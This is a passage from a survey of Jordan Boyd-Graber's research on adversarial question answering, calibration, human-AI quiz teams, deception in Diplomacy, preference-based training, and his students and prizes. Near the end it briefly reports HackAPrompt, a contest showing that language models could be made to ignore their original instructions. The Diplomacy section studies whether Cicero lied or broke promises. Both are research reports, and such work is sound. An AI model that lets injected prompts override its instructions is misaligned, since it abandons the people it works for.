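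Of the four datasets, TrickMe was the most adversarial against the models of 2020, but its score then fell sharply. The score of AdvQA, the researchers' own dataset, fell least. Of AdvQA's 399 original questions, 182 remained after editing and objections from expert players. One question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for, and GPT-4 answered "Russia" instead of "Putin".

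AdvQA had the advantage of being newer, because its writers worked against 2023 systems. The comparison includes no models newer than 2024, so AdvQA may well have lost that advantage since.

### Confidence

AdvScore doesn't account for how confident a model is, but *GRACE* does, using 243 quiz bowl questions that writers made difficult for GPT-3.5 to answer until near the end of each question. Sung and colleagues held three competitions with 17 human teams and three language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7b.

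The best models were more accurate than most of the humans for much of a question, but they were worse at deciding when to buzz. In a separate survey, players who had the right answer were usually more than 50% likely to buzz, while the models stayed below 45%. The models were typically more likely than people to buzz with a wrong answer. One player said the models "obviously knew a lot" but were bad at judging how well they knew it. Some of the models' mistakes were bizarre, such as answering "Fermat's Little Theorem" and *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe* to a question about Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*.

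To measure calibration, the researchers multiply three numbers at each clue:

(1 − h) × g × c

In this formula, h is the share of humans who have already answered correctly, g is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the model's confidence. A wrong answer with 90% confidence counts as −0.9 if no human has answered correctly yet, but only −0.18 if 80% have. The early mistake counts for more because people who don't know the answer are less likely to notice that the computer is wrong.

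All six models in this part of the study had substantial calibration errors. The human teams were experienced quiz bowl players, who practise calibration, so the results do not show that people in general are better calibrated than language models.

### Questions about sounds

*AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to audio, with 9,690 questions about recordings. Two-thirds come from trivia collections and ask listeners, for example, to name a song or a composer, or to identify a fictional character by voice. The rest come from existing audio datasets.

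People from online trivia communities got 32.13% right when they had to supply the answer themselves, while 18 models averaged 8.86%. With four options to choose from, the humans scored 60.16% and the models 15.65%, which is worse than guessing at random.

The averages exaggerate the gap, because 16 of the models were fairly small open ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested but no longer a current one, scored 17.02% without options and 39.18% with them, still well behind the humans. The human score may also overstate human ability, since the researchers sorted the questions into categories so that participants could answer in the areas they knew.

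It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from hearing. Kabir and colleagues attribute 78% of the models' failures to missing knowledge, although they argue that this often combines with trouble interpreting the sound. The models did need the recordings, since they got almost nothing right from the question's text alone and only 4.26% right when they also had a transcript.

### When players hand over to an AI

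Boyd-Graber told Maryland Today that the aim behind QANTA's victories was to find better ways to evaluate AI, not to earn bragging rights. His group has since moved from contests against computers to teams that include them.

He had planned for this at Colorado, where he won a CAREER grant, the NSF's award for early-career faculty. The grant later moved with him to Maryland. According to the University of Maryland's project page, the research studies how people and computers can answer questions together, word by word. People are better at common sense and unusual language, while computers can store far more facts. In one study from the project, Shi Feng and Boyd-Graber judged a computer's explanations by how much they improved a player's score, and had the program learn which explanations helped each person.

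*AI, Take the Wheel* puts human players and AI systems on the same team. Gor and colleagues ran 24 matches with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems from an open competition. Before each round, the teams chose two AI teammates, which they knew only by nicknames such as "Magicarp".

On tossups, an AI could buzz on its own, but its human teammates could mute it for the rest of the game. One team did so after an AI was given a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence, when the correct answer was Christ. Eight of the nine teams gained points on average by muting, and the teams captured 79% of the gain they would have made with perfect foresight, but they made 73% of their muting decisions later than they should have.

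On bonuses, the humans agreed on a first answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of their two AIs before making a final choice. This allowed the researchers to compare the same team's answers with and without help:

| Answer | Correct |
|---|---:|
| Humans' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
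| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams were therefore good at telling which AI to believe, and they improved with practice. They also reached some correct answers that neither the humans nor the AIs had given at first. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and they gave up a correct answer of their own because of the AIs in 1.7% of cases. They did worst when one AI agreed with their wrong first answer and the other AI was correct, failing to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

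Confidence scores were little help, as a team that chose by confidence was right only 52.3% of the time. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were more useful, and people who saw them were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. The study could not show that the explanations caused this, because the AIs that gave good explanations may also have been better in other ways.

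These teams did well partly because the writers had aimed for questions that neither humans nor AIs could easily answer alone. The AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with current models the humans would probably have less to add. The group plans to add images to the game next. QANTA's *Competitions* page lists a 2026 event with questions that combine pictures and text, but gives no date.

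## Who has he worked with and trained, and how has the work been recognised?

Boyd-Graber has worked with several of the same colleagues for more than a decade. Students were lead authors on many of his best-known papers, and six of his 21 former doctoral students have become professors. He has won prizes for work on both topic models and question answering, and he joined the ACL board as an elected member in 2025.

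### Colleagues

Boyd-Graber and Philip Resnik, his postdoctoral supervisor, have published papers together from 2010 to 2025, mostly about topic models. In the early 2010s they and a doctoral student, Viet-An Nguyen, built models that track who changes the subject in a conversation, since controlling the topic can be a sign of influence. In *Tea Party in the House* (2015), they and Kristina Miler combined topic modelling with a method that political scientists use to place legislators on an ideological scale. They applied the combined model to Republicans in the US Congress of 2011–2013.

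Boyd-Graber and Hal Daumé III, another Maryland computer scientist, studied when a computer should act before it has the whole sentence. Quiz bowl players and simultaneous interpreters both face this problem. German often puts the main verb at the end, so someone interpreting into English has to wait for it or guess. The title of their 2014 paper with Alvin Grissom II and others, *Don't Until the Final Verb Wait*, imitates this word order. Boyd-Graber, HyoJung Han and Marine Carpuat later combined the two tasks in *SimQA* (2022), where a system translates a question word by word and has to answer it as soon as possible. If the translation loses a name or a date, the answer is likely to be late or wrong.

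Leah Findlater, who studies how people use computers, and Kevin Seppi of Brigham Young University worked with him on tools that let people steer topic models. Part of the money came from the NSF grant that he and Findlater passed back and forth as they changed universities. One of the tools, ALTO (2016), uses topics to help people label documents faster, much as BASS did nine years later.

While at Google in Zürich, he helped build two datasets of claims for testing fact-checking software. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (2020) contains real claims about climate change. Its lead author, Thomas Diggelmann, was a master's student at ETH Zürich. For *Fool Me Twice* (2021), Julian Eisenschlos and colleagues collected claims through a game that uses Wikipedia. This is the FM2 dataset from the AdvScore comparison.

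The largest grant in Boyd-Graber's CV is for public health. The National Institutes of Health gave about $3.9 million to a team led by Quynh Nguyen for Rosie, a chatbot that answers new mothers' questions. In one study from this collaboration, researchers found 2,727 unstated assumptions and implications in 500 questions about pregnancy and infant care. Question-answering systems gave more complete answers when they had this information.

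### Lying and cooperation in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. Players negotiate, mostly in private, and then submit their moves at the same time. There are no dice, and a player often needs someone else's support to win a battle, so players form alliances. Anyone who wants to win alone eventually has to break them. The game suits research on deception because the moves show whether players kept their promises.

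In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), Niculae, Kumar and colleagues looked for warning signs in 145,000 messages from 249 online games. They compared friendships that ended in betrayal with lasting friendships of similar length, using only messages sent while the two players were still helping each other. Future betrayers were more positive than players in lasting friendships, and they talked less about future plans than their victims did.

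The betrayers were also slightly more polite than their victims, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. CNN, the Huffington Post and *New York* magazine nevertheless put politeness in their headlines. Niculae and colleagues could predict betrayals better than the players could, but the players were easy to beat, because the study counted only victims who were still helping their betrayers and so had presumably not seen the betrayal coming.

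In the next study, *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues had players mark their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies. The 84 players exchanged 17,289 messages in 12 games, each lasting over a month. The best program detected lies about as well as the players did, according to the University of Maryland's *Pubs (Authors)*.

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI that negotiates in English and scored more than twice the human average in an online Diplomacy league. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it was good at negotiating or only at tactics. Cicero won 20 of their 24 games against people. But it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good.

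Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered their planned moves. If a player then adopted a suggestion that was not in the plan, the researchers counted this as persuasion. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%.

Communication also made little difference when Cicero played against copies of itself. Playing as France instead of Russia added an average of 2.8 supply centres, the territories that count towards victory. Replacing random messages with messages about the game's moves added only 0.2, which could have been chance.

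People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But a program that compared players' promises with their moves found that Cicero broke promises less often than people did. This finding is less certain than the persuasion result, because about half of the broken promises the program flagged were false alarms. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered negotiation. That seems right for Cicero, but it is an old system, and current language models may be much more persuasive.

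In a follow-up, *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues tried to detect offers that hide a trap. Their program uses the wording of the message and Cicero's estimates of how good a position is. Such offers are hard to study because they make up less than 1.7% of the messages in the 2020 games.

### Doctoral students

Boyd-Graber lists 21 former and 12 current doctoral students in his September 2026 CV. The 21 include some who later changed supervisors, so he did not see all of them through to a doctorate. Nine went to Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft, and six became professors:

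| Student | Years with him | Subject | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|
| He He | 2011–2016 | Trading speed against accuracy | Assistant professor, New York University |
| Mohit Iyyer | 2012–2017 | Neural networks for QA | Associate professor, University of Maryland |
| Alvin Grissom II | 2012–2017 | Learning to act on partial sentences | Associate professor, Haverford College |
| Shudong Hao | 2015–2017 | Multilingual topic models | Assistant professor, Stevens Institute of Technology |
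| Shi Feng | 2017–2021 | Modelling what users know | Assistant professor, George Washington University |
| Chen Zhao | 2018–2022 | Answering complex questions | Assistant professor, NYU Shanghai |

The CV is out of date for Iyyer and Grissom. It lists Iyyer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, but the CLIP Lab now lists him as faculty, so he has returned to the university where he earned his doctorate. It also lists Grissom as an assistant professor, which is an earlier rank. Hao's post comes from the CV alone and may have changed.

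Several of these students worked on more than one of Boyd-Graber's main subjects. He He, whom Daumé co-supervised, worked on both quiz bowl and simultaneous translation. Iyyer, whom Daumé also co-supervised, led the 2014 paper on QANTA, whose neural network depended on grammatical structure. A year later, Iyyer, Boyd-Graber and colleagues showed that a network that ignores word order could rival such methods at classifying texts.

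Denis Peskov, who led the 2020 study of lying, is now a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. He published his later papers under the name Peskoff to distinguish himself from the son of the Kremlin's spokesman.

### Undergraduates

Some of Boyd-Graber's undergraduates also led major projects. Eric Wallace was the first author of *Trick Me If You Can* and went on to a PhD at Berkeley. Chenglei Si, now a doctoral student at Stanford, led a 2024 study in which 80 crowdworkers checked facts. Those who read a language model's explanations were faster than those who used a search engine and about as accurate, but they trusted wrong explanations too much.

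Sander Schulhoff led HackAPrompt in 2023, a worldwide contest in which people tried to make language models ignore their original instructions. Participants submitted over 600,000 prompts against three leading models of the time. Schulhoff, Boyd-Graber and their colleagues concluded that the models were vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. Schulhoff later founded the organisations HackAPrompt and Learn Prompting.

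### Do people prefer what helps them?

Developers often train language models on people's preferences. People compare two responses, and the developer trains the model to produce more responses like the ones they chose. This assumes that people can tell which response will help them.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 126 people and 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. Language models wrote two plans for each question. Participants chose the plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random and had three minutes to find the answer with a calculator or a search tool. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

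They measured helpfulness with item response theory, the method behind AdvScore, giving each question a separate difficulty for each plan. Because the method allows for skill, a plan does not look good just because stronger participants happened to receive it. The estimates use both whether a person's first answer was right and, if so, how long it took:

expected log time = baseline + sharpness × (difficulty − skill)

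Here, sharpness is how strongly the time depends on the gap between difficulty and skill. The more helpful of the two plans for a question is the one with the lower difficulty.

The table shows how often each method of choosing between the plans picked the more helpful one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Reward models are programs, usually trained on human preferences, that score responses. Developers use them to train language models.

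| Way of choosing | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---:|---:|
| The plan most people preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o preferred | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan that worked better for GPT-4o | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

On trivia, all six reward models were better at predicting what people preferred than what helped them, but on maths only two were.

People tended to prefer shorter plans, and in trivia they also liked plans that repeated words from the question. Attractive wording could mislead them too. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, most people preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" to one that mentioned his "major films". But searching for the hit led five users to an irrelevant page about *John Carter*. Everyone with the less popular plan answered correctly on their first try, compared with two-thirds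 of those with the popular one.

The percentages in the table probably understate how useful preferences are. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the researchers must sometimes have misjudged which of two plans was better, and those mistakes push every score towards 50%. In a second result that avoids this problem, people did about equally well whether they received the plan they had chosen or the one they had rejected. This suggests that their choices were a poor guide even to what would help them personally.

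Balepur and colleagues argue that developers should also train models on what happens when people use the models' responses. They did not train a model this way in that study, and their questions had clear right answers, which many requests for advice do not. But in an earlier project, Balepur, Boyd-Graber and others trained a language model to write memory aids for vocabulary, using both students' preferences and how well the students learned. Its memory aids were as effective as GPT-4's and cost much less to produce, which suggests that the approach can work.

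A $1.2 million NSF grant that runs from 2024 to 2028 supported the study of plans. Boyd-Graber leads the project, and Grissom is one of the other investigators. According to the University of Maryland, the project aims to help models adapt to people's different needs and backgrounds. For example, a child and a college student who ask why the sky is blue should get different answers.

### Prizes

Most of Boyd-Graber's prizes are for papers at academic conferences. NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference, IUI covers intelligent user interfaces, and CoNLL, NAACL and EMNLP are NLP conferences.

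| Year | Prize | Paper or reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Honourable mention for best student paper, NeurIPS | *Reading Tea Leaves* |
| 2015 | Best paper, CoNLL | *Making the Most of Crowdsourced Document Annotations* |
| 2015 | Best demonstration, NeurIPS | *Interactive Incremental Question Answering* |
| 2015 | Karen Spärck Jones Award | His research as a whole |
| 2016 | Best paper, NAACL | Probably *Feuding Families and Former Friends* |
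| 2017 | NSF CAREER award | His proposal on people and computers answering questions together |
| 2018 | Honourable mention for best student paper, IUI | Alison Smith's study of an interactive topic model |
| 2023 | Best theme paper, EMNLP | Probably the HackAPrompt paper |
| 2025 | Outstanding paper, NAACL | One of four papers, including the one on AdvScore |

Boyd-Graber's CV lists the conference and year of each paper prize but not the paper. The matches between prize and paper are fairly safe for 2009 and for the two conference prizes in 2015, because he lists only one paper at each of those conferences that year. The 2023 theme prize fits HackAPrompt because EMNLP had a track that year on large language models and the future of NLP, and his other main-conference papers there were about translation and misleading video headlines. *Feuding Families*, which Iyyer led, is about how relationships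 between fictional characters change over time.

The Karen Spärck Jones Award is named after a British pioneer of information retrieval, the study of how to search large collections. In 2016, Boyd-Graber gave a keynote called "Machine Learning Shouldn't be a Black Box" at the European Conference on Information Retrieval.

His first listed prize is an AI research award from the International Science and Engineering Fair, which he won in 2000, before he started at Caltech. Two of his most recent are for organising other people's reviews as an area chair for ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system that several NLP conferences share. It named him an outstanding area chair in July 2025 and January 2026.

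### Offices in the ACL

Boyd-Graber recalled in 2022 that he had criticised hybrid conferences for treating online participants as "separate but equal". EMNLP then invited him to be its first virtual poster chair, and soon afterwards he agreed to be a program chair of the ACL's 2023 conference. He wanted to make online attendance cheaper and give online participants more chances to talk to those attending in person.

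He shared the job with Anna Rogers and Naoaki Okazaki. They changed how the conference reviewed papers, giving area chairs a clearer workflow and trying to find more suitable reviewers for work outside the mainstream of NLP. They and Marzena Karpinska then published a 33-page report that analysed what affects reviews and identified the problems authors complained about most. They hoped it would make the conference's decisions more transparent and give future chairs evidence. Boyd-Graber's term on the ACL's board runs from 2025 to 2028.
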